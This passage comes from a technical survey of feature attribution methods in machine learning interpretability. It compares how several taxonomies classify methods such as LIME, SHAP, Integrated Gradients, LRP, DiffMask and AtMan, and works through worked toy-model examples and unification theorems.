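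These taxonomies also include some methods that use no gradients in the gradient and backpropagation family. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, turns each feature map into a mask for the image, runs the network on the masked image and uses the resulting class score as the weight of that map. Ablation-CAM sets one channel of a layer to zero at a time and records how much the class score falls, which is leave-one-out applied inside the network. Both methods are in the family because they produce the same kind of map as Grad-CAM, although they compute its weights differently.

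Later in the survey, Sarpong and Commey describe every attribution method as a point in a space whose dimensions are value functions, baselines, paths and perturbations. These dimensions leave out the conservation rule, so two versions of LRP that use different rules occupy the same point.

### Where each scheme puts five methods

The table below compares the schemes. A dash means that the description of the scheme's classes does not mention the method.

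| Scheme | Leave-one-out | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way schemes | perturbation | perturbation | perturbation | gradient or backpropagation | gradient or backpropagation |
| Atanasova and colleagues | perturbation | simplification | perturbation (Shapley sampling) | gradient | – |
| Hunklinger and Ferruz | perturbation, by their definition | surrogate | perturbation | gradient | decomposition |
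| Lyu and colleagues | input intervention | input intervention | input intervention | backpropagation (gradient) | backpropagation (propagation) |
| Danilevsky and colleagues | – | surrogate model, using input perturbation | – | first-derivative saliency | an operation of its own |
| Sarpong and Commey | perturbation distribution | perturbation distribution | value function | reference and path | conservation rule |

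All the schemes connect Integrated Gradients with derivatives or paths, and those that mention leave-one-out treat it as a change to the input. They disagree most about LIME. Three schemes group it with leave-one-out, two put it in a class based on the fitted model, and Danilevsky and colleagues use both labels.

### Access, operation and score

Lyu and colleagues criticise some older classifications for mixing properties, including those that divide explanations into "example-based", "local" and "global". These categories overlap, since an explanation can be both example-based and local.

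The schemes in the table have a similar problem, because they mix three criteria. *Access* is what the user needs from the model, such as its outputs, gradients or individual layers. The *operation* is what the user does to get the scores. The *object* is the quantity used as the score.

| Method | Access | Operation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | outputs | remove one feature and rerun | change in the output |
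| LIME | outputs | remove random groups, rerun and fit a model | coefficient of the fitted model |
| SHAP by sampling | outputs | add features in random orders and rerun | average change in the output |
| KernelSHAP | outputs | remove groups, rerun and fit a model | coefficient that equals the Shapley value |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | differentiate along a line | average derivative times the change in the feature |
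| LRP | layers | pass relevance backwards by a rule | share of the output |

Grouping these methods by the model access they need gives nearly the same result as grouping them by how they work, because the methods that need only outputs are also the ones that alter the input and rerun the model. People who use two-way schemes can therefore leave their criterion unstated, since either one puts LIME with leave-one-out and LRP with Integrated Gradients.

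The criteria can classify the same method differently. Suppose a user has access only to a model's outputs and wants its gradient. They can increase one feature by 0.001, rerun the model and divide the change in the output by 0.001. For the toy model f(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) + min(1, 2x3) at the input (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), doing this for each feature gives (1, 1, 2), which is the exact gradient. This method is an input intervention when classified by access and operation, but a gradient attribution when classified by the object it computes.

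The names of the classes also come from different criteria. "Gradient" and "perturbation" suggest something a user does, whereas "surrogate" and "simplification" refer to the model whose coefficients become the scores. "Decomposition" suggests that the scores are parts of the output, but this is also true of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which satisfy completeness. If classes depended only on what the scores represent, LRP, SHAP and Integrated Gradients would belong together. Hunklinger and Ferruz keep LRP separate because it works through the model's internal components, a criterion based on what the method can access and how it operates.

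SHAP is the hardest to classify because the name covers both a kind of score and several ways of computing it. Shapley sampling fits Atanasova and colleagues' perturbation class, but KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the outputs, so it would meet their description of simplification. TreeSHAP uses the structure of a decision tree and needs access to the model's internals. If all three use the same definition of an absent feature, they estimate the same scores. Sarpong and Commey can group these methods together because they define their Shapley family by the score being estimated.

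Mixing the criteria does little harm when a taxonomy only organises the chapters of a survey, but it causes problems when someone draws a conclusion about a whole class of methods. For example, the number of model runs depends on the operation, so LIME and KernelSHAP would need the same number if both used 1,000 masks. Whether the scores satisfy completeness depends on the object, which differs between the two methods. Calling both "perturbation methods" therefore helps readers estimate the number of model runs but not interpret the scores.

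### Are surrogates a kind of input intervention?

The main argument for nesting surrogates under input intervention is that LIME must intervene on inputs to collect data before it can fit its regression. A user could even save the altered inputs and outputs from one LIME run and use them to compute RISE scores instead. It would be strange if that choice, made after all queries to the model had finished, turned a surrogate method into an intervention.

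The methods also all use unrealistic inputs, a weakness that Slack and colleagues' attack exploits. Lyu and colleagues treat that attack as a problem for feature erasure in general, whereas if surrogate methods were put in a separate class, readers could think leave-one-out is safe from it.

The argument for putting surrogate methods in a separate class starts with their fitting step. A leave-one-out score is the difference between two outputs the model produced, so only its interpretation is open to question. A LIME coefficient also depends on how well the linear model fits the outputs. Danilevsky and colleagues raise a related concern that a surrogate and the original model may reach their predictions through completely different mechanisms.

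Lyu and colleagues give the example of a model whose decision boundary is a circle, with the input inside it. Suppose the output is 1 inside the circle and 0 outside, and the input is at the centre. A linear surrogate fitted to points scattered evenly around the centre gives both coordinates a coefficient of zero, because moving left has the same effect as moving right, and moving up has the same effect as moving down. But an intervention that moves either coordinate far enough to leave the circle changes the output from 1 to 0. More samples would not help the surrogate, because a linear model cannot represent a circle.

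A further argument against nesting is that a surrogate doesn't have to alter the input. Sarpong and Commey describe MAPLE, which uses an ensemble of decision trees to choose the training examples relevant to the input and to weight them. It then fits a local linear model to those examples. The coefficients serve as an attribution, as in LIME, but the data points are existing records rather than altered copies of the input.

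Surrogate and input-intervention methods are overlapping classes. LIME and KernelSHAP belong to both, leave-one-out changes the input but fits no surrogate, and MAPLE fits a surrogate without intervening on the input. Lyu and colleagues' nesting of surrogates within interventions is therefore accurate for the two surrogate methods they discuss, LIME and SHAP, but not for every local surrogate. A three-way scheme can accommodate them all if its classes are allowed to overlap.

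### Masks found by gradient descent

In 2017, Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi proposed Meaningful Perturbations, which searches for a small part of an image whose removal lowers the output as much as possible. Let r_i be the share of feature i to remove, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Leaving aside an extra term that keeps the mask smooth, the search minimises

$$f\big((1-r)\odot x + r\odot x'\big) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d} r_i$$

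The first term is the model's output on the altered input. The second penalises large masks, and λ controls the size of the penalty. Because r_i can take any value between 0 and 1, the search can use gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the mask in the direction that reduces the sum of the two terms fastest.

Optimizing a mask by gradient descent is an input intervention by *operation*, since every step runs the unchanged model on an altered image. Its *access* requirements put it with gradient methods, because gradient descent needs derivatives from inside the model. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless include it in their perturbation family, which they describe as requiring only black-box access. Its *object* is the mask itself, which records how much of each feature the search removed, rather than a derivative or a change in output.

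One could reply that the gradients are only a tool for finding the mask and that a slower black-box search would do the same job. This would be true if both searches found the best mask, but gradients can affect where the search ends up. The derivative of the output with respect to r_i is

$$-(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

evaluated at the altered input. Apart from the sign, this is the same product that Integrated Gradients averages along its line. It is also zero wherever the model is saturated.

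The toy model shows the consequences. At the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros and λ = 0.7, the best mask removes only x3. The output falls to 1 and the penalty is 0.7, for a total of 1.7. Removing nothing gives a total of 2, and removing everything gives 2.1. The result of gradient descent depends on where it starts:

| Starting mask | Final mask | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 |
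| (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | (1, 1, 1) | 2.1 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.7 |

In the first case, both terms of the model are saturated, so the search cannot detect that removing a feature could help. In the second, the search has already removed enough of x1 and x2 to leave the flat region, and each further reduction in the output outweighs the penalty. Trying all eight combinations of present and absent features would have found the best mask immediately, but this is impossible with 50,000 pixels, so the method uses gradients.

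The best mask also depends on λ. At λ = 0.4, removing everything gives a total of 1.2, while removing only x3 gives 1.4. A later method, Extremal Perturbations, avoids this dependence by fixing the size of the mask in advance and looking for the most effective mask of that size.

### DiffMask

Optimising a new mask for every input is slow. DiffMask, which Nicola De Cao and colleagues introduced for text models in 2020, instead trains a small network to predict which words to mask. During training, this network takes the model's internal representations of the words as input and outputs a mask. The unchanged model then runs on the masked text. The training objective rewards masking as many words as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. The choice to keep or mask a word has no useful derivative, so De Cao and colleagues use a smoothed version that gradients can pass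 through.

After training, DiffMask can explain a new prediction without running the model on any masked version of the text, because it predicts the mask directly from the model's internal representations. Classified by operation, it is therefore an input-intervention method during training and a method that inspects the model's internal state afterward. Lyu and colleagues place it under input intervention, which fits the training stage. By access it is a white-box method, and its object is a selection of words.

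DiffMask also resembles a surrogate method because both train a second model. But a surrogate learns to reproduce the original model's outputs, and its coefficients become the explanation, whereas DiffMask's small network learns to produce masks, and its parameters need no interpretation. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar method for images, by Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal, and note that the additional model needs its own validation. If DiffMask's network predicts a poor mask for an unusual text, the explanation could be wrong even though the training used real interventions. The user can check by running the original model on the masked text and comparing the outputs.

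De Cao and colleagues predict masks both for speed and to avoid what Lyu and colleagues call *hindsight bias*. Suppose a model answers a question by selecting the answer from a paragraph. If we mask everything in the paragraph except the answer, the model will probably select the same answer, since it has nothing else to choose from. A search for the smallest sufficient set of words would then return just the answer, although the model may have needed the rest of the paragraph to find it. DiffMask's network predicts the mask from what the model has computed so far, so it cannot try masks on the new text until one works.

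Lyu and colleagues report that DiffMask was more faithful than several other methods, including Integrated Gradients, but only on synthetic tasks designed so that researchers knew which words mattered. This result supports the method's design but doesn't show how accurate its masks are on ordinary text.

### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP averages gradients over baselines x′ drawn from the data and random points on the line between each baseline and the input:

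$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here α is a random number between 0 and 1. For a single baseline, the average over α is Integrated Gradients.

GradientSHAP is a gradient method by access and operation, because it needs derivatives and never replaces some features while leaving the others unchanged. It is grouped with Shapley methods because of how the quantity it computes is interpreted. SHAP often represents missing features by averaging over values from the data, and GradientSHAP averages over baselines from the data.

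Sarpong and Commey list GradientSHAP in their table of Shapley methods and later mention it as a path method that changes the baseline of Integrated Gradients. They give the same formula for Expected Gradients, which they list only in their table of path methods. A user who compared GradientSHAP with Expected Gradients could therefore seem to be comparing two families while running the same calculation twice.

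GradientSHAP does not always estimate Shapley values. For example, consider the model f(x1, x2) = x1²·x2 at the input (1, 1), with every baseline at (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1 only when both features are present, so the Shapley values are 1/2 each. As the number of samples grows, GradientSHAP instead converges on 2/3 for x1 and 1/3 for x2, because the output responds more strongly to x1 along the line from the baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey call GradientSHAP an estimator of the expected Shapley value, which is accurate only for models where the value it converges on equals the expected Shapley value.

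### AtMan

AtMan, which Björn Deiseroth and colleagues introduced in 2023, alters the calculation inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and leaves the input unchanged. To score each word, it reduces the model's attention to that word and measures how much less likely a chosen output becomes. It can also reduce attention to similar words or image patches at the same time, which helps with redundant features that leave-one-out would miss.

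AtMan is a feature attribution method because its *object* is a score for each part of the input. Its *access* requirements are unusual, since the user must be able to change the model's attention calculations but does not need gradients. Avoiding gradients saves memory, because calculating them usually requires storing many intermediate results. An ordinary interface to a commercial language model provides access to neither the attention calculations nor the gradients.

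AtMan intervenes inside the model, so it is not an input intervention. It would fit better in the other branch of Lyu and colleagues' counterfactual intervention class, which contains changes to the model's internal representations. The fit is still imperfect, because they divide that branch into methods that target individual neurons and methods that target higher-level features such as syntax, while AtMan targets the flow of information from a particular input word.

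The boundary between the two branches is also unclear, because an intervention inside the model can produce exactly the same output as an intervention on the input. In a standard transformer, information moves between word positions only through attention. If no other position attends to a word in any layer, the word cannot affect the calculations at those positions. This has the same effect on them as deleting the word while leaving its place in the sequence empty.

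AtMan's partial reductions in attention usually have no such equivalent. If the model gives a word half as much attention, the word still has some influence, and there may be no edited sentence that produces the same result. A related method for image networks, by Karl Schulz and colleagues, adds noise to the model's internal activations to find out which parts of the image its prediction depends on. Sarpong and Commey include this method in their perturbation family, alongside occlusion and LIME. Lyu and colleagues' scheme would separate it from both, because their scheme takes into account where the change happens.

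## When do the three families compute the same numbers?

All three families have now scored the toy model f(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) + min(1, 2x3) at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The table groups the methods by the numbers they give:

| Scores for (x1, x2, x3) | Input intervention | Local surrogate | Gradients and propagation rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | – | – | plain gradient, gradient × input, LRP's basic rule |
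| (0, 0, 1) | leave-one-out | random masks, as p approaches 1 | – |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Shapley value by sampling | random masks at p = 0.5, KernelSHAP | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| (1, 1, 1) | adding each feature alone | random masks, as p approaches 0 | – |

Methods that compute the same numbers don't always belong to the same family. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value are both input interventions, but they disagree about x1 and x2. The Shapley value agrees with Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method that never removes a feature. Some of these matches hold for every model, while others depend on properties specific to this one.

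### Random masks and Shapley values

Take a linear surrogate fitted to masks that keep each feature independently with probability p, all with equal weight. Because the features switch on and off independently, each coefficient is the mean output with its feature on minus the mean output with it off:

$$w_i(p) = \mathbb{E}_S\left[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\right]$$

Here F(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and S is a random set that contains each of the other features with probability p, so every coefficient is an average of intervention effects. As p approaches 1, S almost always contains all the other features, and the coefficient approaches the leave-one-out score. As p approaches 0, S is almost always empty, and the coefficient approaches the effect of adding the feature alone. These results hold for any model. On the toy model, the coefficient of x1 is 1 − p.

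At p = 0.5, the surrogate is also a rescaled version of RISE, which scores a feature by the average output when that feature is visible. Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME's coefficients for images approach

$$w_i = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)$$

when the kernel is wide and the number of samples is large. The first expectation is the RISE score. RISE gave the toy model (1.5, 1.5, 1.75), with an average output of 1.25, and the formula turns these scores into (0.5, 0.5, 1). If the two methods use the same masks and replacement values, they always rank the features identically.

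Averaging the surrogate over all values of p gives the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 w_i(p)\,dp$$

The probability of drawing a particular set of s other features is p^s(1 − p)^(d−1−s), and its integral over p from 0 to 1 is s!(d − s − 1)!/d!, which is the weight in the Shapley formula. For x1 in the toy model, the average of 1 − p is 1/2.

A single fit at p = 0.5 matches the Shapley values here only because no effect in the toy model involves more than two features. For the model x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), that fit gives each feature 1/4, while the Shapley values are 1/3 and the leave-one-out scores are 1. A fit with KernelSHAP's weights gives the Shapley values for any model.

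### Removal as an integral of derivatives

Calculus connects gradients with leave-one-out. If the output has no jumps, removing a feature changes it by the integral of the derivative along that feature's coordinate:

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) = \int_{x'_i}^{x_i} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_1, \dots, t, \dots, x_d)\,dt$$

For x3 in the toy model, the derivative is 2 while t is below 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so the integral is 1. The plain gradient uses only the endpoint, where the derivative is 0. For x1, the derivative is 0 for all t because x2 stays at 1 and keeps the first term at its cap. Leave-one-out therefore overcomes saturation caused by the feature itself, but not by another feature.

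By the same equation, leave-one-out with a zero baseline equals gradient × input if the model is linear in each feature with the others held fixed, as x1·x2 is. The derivative is then constant along each coordinate. The relation between leave-one-out and the gradient fails for a random forest because its output changes in jumps.

The Shapley value applies the same equation along many routes. Each order of adding features traces a path from the baseline to the input that changes one coordinate at a time. Integrated Gradients takes the straight line instead, so Deng and colleagues describe the Shapley value as a discrete counterpart of path methods. The two can give different answers because the derivatives along these paths can differ. For f(x1, x2) = x1·x2² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives

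$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \frac{2}{3}$$

The Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2), because the output rises only once both features are present.

The Shapley value depends only on the outputs with each feature fully on or fully off, and x1·x2² equals x1·x2 on those four inputs. Similarly, if the toy model's first term were min(1, x1 + 3x2), either feature alone would still reach the cap, so leave-one-out, random masks, the Shapley value and every other on/off method would give the same scores as before. Integrated Gradients would change from (0.5, 0.5, 1) to (0.25, 0.75, 1), because x2 raises the output three times as fast as x1 until the cap.

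The agreement on the original toy model comes from its symmetry. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness and treat x1 and x2 alike, so each must split the first term equally. Whether values between the baseline and the actual value should affect the scores depends on whether the feature can take them, as a salary can but the presence of a word in a sentence cannot.

### Agreement among gradient methods

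Gradient methods and propagation rules match one another under narrower conditions. Deng and colleagues report that LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient × input if all the network's activation functions are ReLUs. They also report that LRP-ε is equivalent to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule if the network has no biases (constants added inside its layers) and its activation functions output zero when their input is zero.

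In a ReLU network without biases, halving the input halves the output. The gradient is then constant along the line from zero to the input, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also equals gradient × input. For example, all four methods give ReLU(2x1 − x2) the scores (2, −1) at (1, 1), if the ε in LRP-ε is negligible. Leave-one-out gives (1, −1), and the Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5). Biases can make the four methods give different scores, as the constant 1 in the toy model's cap does.

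*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows more generally that an attribution equals gradient × input plus a remainder if it satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity and its scores cannot change too abruptly. The paper suggests that known faults of gradient × input, such as its tendency to act as an edge detector, may therefore carry over to other methods. Whether they do depends on the size of the remainder. If the corners of the toy model were slightly rounded to make it smooth, gradient × input would still assign almost nothing to the inputs, so nearly all of the total of 2 that Integrated Gradients distributes would be remainder.

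### A surrogate that equals SmoothGrad

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that a surrogate method and a gradient method have the same expected scores. The surrogate method is C-LIME (Continuous LIME), a variant of LIME for numerical features. It adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of switching features off, runs the model on the noisy copies and fits a linear model to the outputs. It gives every copy equal weight, because Gaussian noise already favours nearby points, and it has no complexity penalty.

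Let a be a noisy copy of x, with independent noise of variance σ² on each feature. C-LIME chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(a) - w^\top a - b\right)^2\right]$$

Since the noise is independent across features, each weight is the slope of an ordinary regression on one feature:

$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(a_i - x_i)f(a)\right]}{\sigma^2}$$

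No derivative appears in this formula, but *Stein's lemma*, a fact about the Gaussian distribution, introduces one. With a single feature, let q be the density of the noisy value. Its derivative is q′(t) = −(t − x)q(t)/σ², so

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-x)f(a)] = \int (t-x)f(t)q(t)\,dt = -\sigma^2\int f(t)q'(t)\,dt = \sigma^2\int f'(t)q(t)\,dt$$

The last step is integration by parts. The boundary terms vanish unless f grows extremely fast, because the Gaussian density falls off so quickly. With several features, the same argument works for each one while the others are fixed. Dividing by σ² gives

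$$w_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(a)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

which is SmoothGrad.

On the toy model with σ = 0.5, both methods give about (0.08, 0.08, 0.32). A surrogate fitted to on/off masks gives (0.5, 0.5, 1) at p = 0.5. In this case, changing how the inputs are altered changes the scores a lot, while replacing the regression with derivatives doesn't change them.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, and their version of Stein's lemma requires derivatives to exist almost everywhere. That condition is too weak, because the function must also have no jumps. For example, a model might output 1 when its single feature is positive and 0 otherwise. At x = 0 with σ = 1, C-LIME gives a slope of about 0.4, but SmoothGrad gives 0 because the derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jump. The theorem therefore holds for ReLU networks but not for random forests.

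The equality also holds only on average over the noise. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of samples SmoothGrad needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number C-LIME needs grows slightly faster than the number of features. One reason for a difference is that each gradient contains a derivative for every feature, whereas each run of the model returns a single number. In their tests on small neural networks with 2, 15 and 11 features, the two methods gave nearly the same scores after about 100 samples, far fewer than the bounds require.

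The theorem lets someone without access to gradients estimate SmoothGrad from the model's outputs alone. Results about one method also carry over to the other. Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad's expected scores cannot change abruptly between nearby inputs if the model's gradient is bounded, and the same guarantee then followed for C-LIME. With a squared penalty of strength λ on the weights, every score is σ²/(σ² + λ) times the SmoothGrad score, so the ranking stays the same.

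For ordinary LIME, the closest gradient method is Integrated Gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that when an image model is linear, LIME's score for a super-pixel tends to the sum, over its pixels, of each weight times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. Summing Integrated Gradients over the super-pixel gives the same number. They then compared each method's top five super-pixels on real networks, measuring overlap as the number of super-pixels in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for a 12-layer network on the same small images, and 0.35 for InceptionV3 on larger photographs. Random choices would give about 0.05. Even where the lists overlapped, the scores were quite different. The relationship is therefore approximate and was weaker on the more complex networks, unlike the equality between C-LIME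 and SmoothGrad.

### Local function approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods from all three families as ways of fitting a simple model. In their framework, *local function approximation*, an explanation is the simple model g* that comes closest to the original model f around an input x0:

$$g^* = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

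G is a class of simple models, here linear ones. The neighbourhood Z determines the random change ξ, which is combined with x0 to give the altered input x_ξ. The loss ℓ measures the disagreement between f and g, and it is valid only if its average is zero exactly when f and g agree on every altered input in the neighbourhood.

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x0 plus Gaussian noise | squared error |
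| SmoothGrad | x0 plus Gaussian noise | gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | x0 plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | x0 times a random number from 0 to 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | x0 times a random number just below 1 | gradient matching |
| LIME | on/off masks, mostly close to x0 | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | on/off masks with the Shapley weights | squared error |
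| Leave-one-out (occlusion) | masks with a single 1 | squared error |

The *gradient-matching* loss compares slopes instead of outputs:

$$\ell = \left\|\nabla_\xi f - \nabla_\xi g\right\|^2$$

A linear g has the same slope everywhere, and the slope with the smallest average squared distance to the gradients in SmoothGrad's neighbourhood is their mean. For the same noisy copies, this gradient fit equals SmoothGrad exactly, whereas C-LIME's squared-error fit equals it only in expectation.

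Two entries in the table do not work as written. In the entry for Integrated Gradients, ξ is a single random number that multiplies the whole input. Differentiating with respect to one number gives one number, the total slope along the line:

$$\frac{d}{d\xi} f(\xi x_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_{0,i}\,\frac{\partial f(\xi x_0)}{\partial x_i}$$

Matching this slope determines only the sum of the scores. In the toy model, any three scores that add up to 2 would match it.

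The proof in the appendix instead uses a vector ξ with one component per feature, which does give each feature its own score. But if the components are independent, the altered inputs fill a box and no longer lie on a line. For x1·x2² at (1, 1), the scores are then (1/3, 1/2), which add up to 5/6, while Integrated Gradients gives (1/3, 2/3). Getting Integrated Gradients requires using a vector whose components all equal the same random number and differentiating with respect to each component separately.

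This correction conflicts with the validity condition. The functions x1 and x2 agree at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the gradient-matching loss is 2 instead of 0. Integrated Gradients can separate the features because it uses slopes in directions that leave the line, so it depends on more than how well g approximates f on the neighbourhood.

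The entry for leave-one-out has masks with a single 1, and the appendix defines the altered input as x0 multiplied by the mask. A mask of (1, 0, 0) then keeps x1 and removes everything else. Fitting the outputs of these inputs would give the toy model (1, 1, 1), the scores for adding each feature alone. The loss in the appendix uses the opposite convention, with the 1 marking the feature to remove, and it fits g to the drop in output:

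$$\ell = \left(f(x_0) - f(x_0 \odot (1-\xi)) - g(\xi)\right)^2$$

This gives the correct leave-one-out scores of (0, 0, 1), but g now approximates the drop instead of the model. If the altered inputs are the ones that keep a single feature, the loss also fails the validity condition, because it is zero on the toy model even though g is 0 at the first altered input, (1, 0, 0), and f is 1 there.

Both problems would disappear if the neighbourhood consisted of the d inputs with one feature missing and the surrogate were f(x0) minus the scores of the missing features. The surrogate would then match the original model on all d inputs, so leave-one-out would fit the framework. The fit would be trivial, though, because there are d scores and d outputs to match.

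### Weights or contributions

Han and colleagues suggest choosing methods by *model recovery*. If the original model belongs to the class of simple models, the explanation should be able to reproduce it. For linear models with numerical features, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient return the model's weights, while the other five methods return each weight times the feature's value. They therefore recommend the first three for such data, or versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient × input without the multiplication by the input.

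The difference comes from the surrogate's input. In the house-price model, a surrogate given the area returns the area's weight, 2,000, while one told only whether the area is present returns the area's contribution, 200,000. Both surrogates describe the model correctly, so the fact that model recovery favours weights does not show that contributions are less faithful.

Han and colleagues also object that on/off methods can miss oscillations in a model. The model sin(πx) outputs 0 at both x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, so removing the feature doesn't change the output. Integrated Gradients evaluates the derivative along the whole line between these points, but it also gives 0, because completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in output and this model has only one feature.

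### No free lunch

Han and colleagues prove a *no-free-lunch theorem*, which limits how widely any explanation can be accurate. They define the distance between a model and a class of simple models as the smallest worst-case loss that any member of the class can achieve over all inputs:

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\;\max_{x}\;\ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

The theorem states that if an explanation has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood, some other neighbourhood contains a point where its loss is at least d(f, G), the worst-case loss of the best simple model. In the proof, the second neighbourhood is the line from x0 to the input where the explanation's loss is highest. The loss at that input is the explanation's worst-case loss, so it cannot be smaller than d(f, G).

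The second term of the toy model, min(1, 2x3), illustrates this for x3 between 0 and 1. Near x3 = 1, the output is constant, so a flat line at 1 is a perfect explanation. At x3 = 0, the line still gives 1 while the true output is 0, a squared error of 1. The best straight line for the whole range, 0.25 + x3, is never off by more than 0.25, so its worst squared error is 0.0625. The flat line's error is larger, as the theorem requires.

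The theorem supports Han and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can identify the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. However, the second neighbourhood can extend to the edge of the input space, where few people would expect a local explanation to hold, so the theorem doesn't show that two neighbourhoods of practical interest need different explanations. It also doesn't constrain explanations of linear models, because a linear surrogate can match such a model everywhere, which makes d(f, G) zero.

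### Methods outside the framework

Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT, LRP, guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks. These methods can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, so their scores cannot depend only on how well g approximates that function. Han and colleagues also exclude methods that discard the sign of the gradient, because their scores cannot reproduce negative weights.

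They exclude Grad-CAM and two related methods as "model-independent", a label they also give guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks. The label is questionable for Grad-CAM, because its maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) draws a similar boundary for a different reason. Its probabilistic framework describes methods through distributions of altered inputs, so it leaves out Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT, which alter the function instead. Methods on opposite sides of the boundary can still give the same scores. DeepLIFT is outside both frameworks but matches Integrated Gradients on the toy model.

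### Splitting a model into joint effects

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, start from the removal framework of Covert and colleagues and add a more precise account of how methods handle interactions. They write the model as a sum of functions, one for each set of features, where each function contains the effect that appears only when the whole set is present. When removal means switching to a baseline, inclusion and exclusion give these joint effects:

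$$g_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,F(T)$$

In the toy model, x1, x2, and x3 each have an effect of 1 on their own. The pair x1 and x2 has a joint effect of F({1,2}) − F({1}) − F({2}) + F(∅) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either feature adds nothing once the other is present. All other joint effects are zero, so the effects sum to 2.

An attribution method then has to decide how much of each joint effect to give each feature involved. Deng and colleagues give the rules for leave-one-out and the Shapley value, and the formula for random masks gives the rule for the surrogate:

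| Method | Share for each of the s features in a joint effect | Score of x1 in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding each feature alone | none, unless s = 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | all of it | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/s | 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Surrogate with masks of probability p | p^(s−1) | 1 − p |

The table shows when these methods must agree. If no features interact, every joint effect with s above 1 is zero, so all four methods give the same scores. If features interact only in pairs, the Shapley value and the surrogate at p = 0.5 agree, because both give each feature half of a pair's joint effect. When a joint effect involves three features, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3 of it and the surrogate gives each 1/4.

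Gevaert and Saeys prove that, under mild conditions, any removal-based attribution can be defined by a behaviour, a decomposition and a rule for combining the decomposition's parts. Each such attribution is therefore a way of dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, even if its inventors didn't have game theory in mind. The game depends on how features are removed, so the same Shapley formula can give different results. For example, if the model is f(x) = x1 and x2 is always a copy of x1 in the dataset, replacing missing features with a fixed baseline gives x2 a Shapley value of 0. Filling them in from the remaining features gives x1 and x2 half each, because x2 reveals the missing x1.

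Gevaert and Saeys include no gradient methods in their lists of examples, which they describe as incomplete. Deng and colleagues describe a related framework that does include them. It expands the model's output into effects of single features and interactions, and covers 14 methods, including Integrated Gradients, LRP, Grad-CAM and the Shapley value. In this framework, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value differ in how they divide an interaction among its features. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients divides each product of powers in proportion to the exponents, so x2 gets twice as much as x1 from x1·x2², while the Shapley value splits the same product equally.

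### Does a shared formula mean a shared explanation?

“Unification” can mean either an equality or a shared template. A theorem shows that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected scores for any suitable model when they use the same noise, so people can substitute one method for the other. Local function approximation is a shared template whose scores depend on the chosen neighbourhood and loss, so it helps people find where two methods differ.

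Templates of this kind are also easy to construct. Any list of scores φ is the set of linear-model weights that minimises the squared distance to φ, so even random scores could be described as the result of a fit. The validity condition is meant to rule this out by requiring the fit to track the original model. Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out, as Han and colleagues formulate them, do not meet the condition, so they lack this safeguard.

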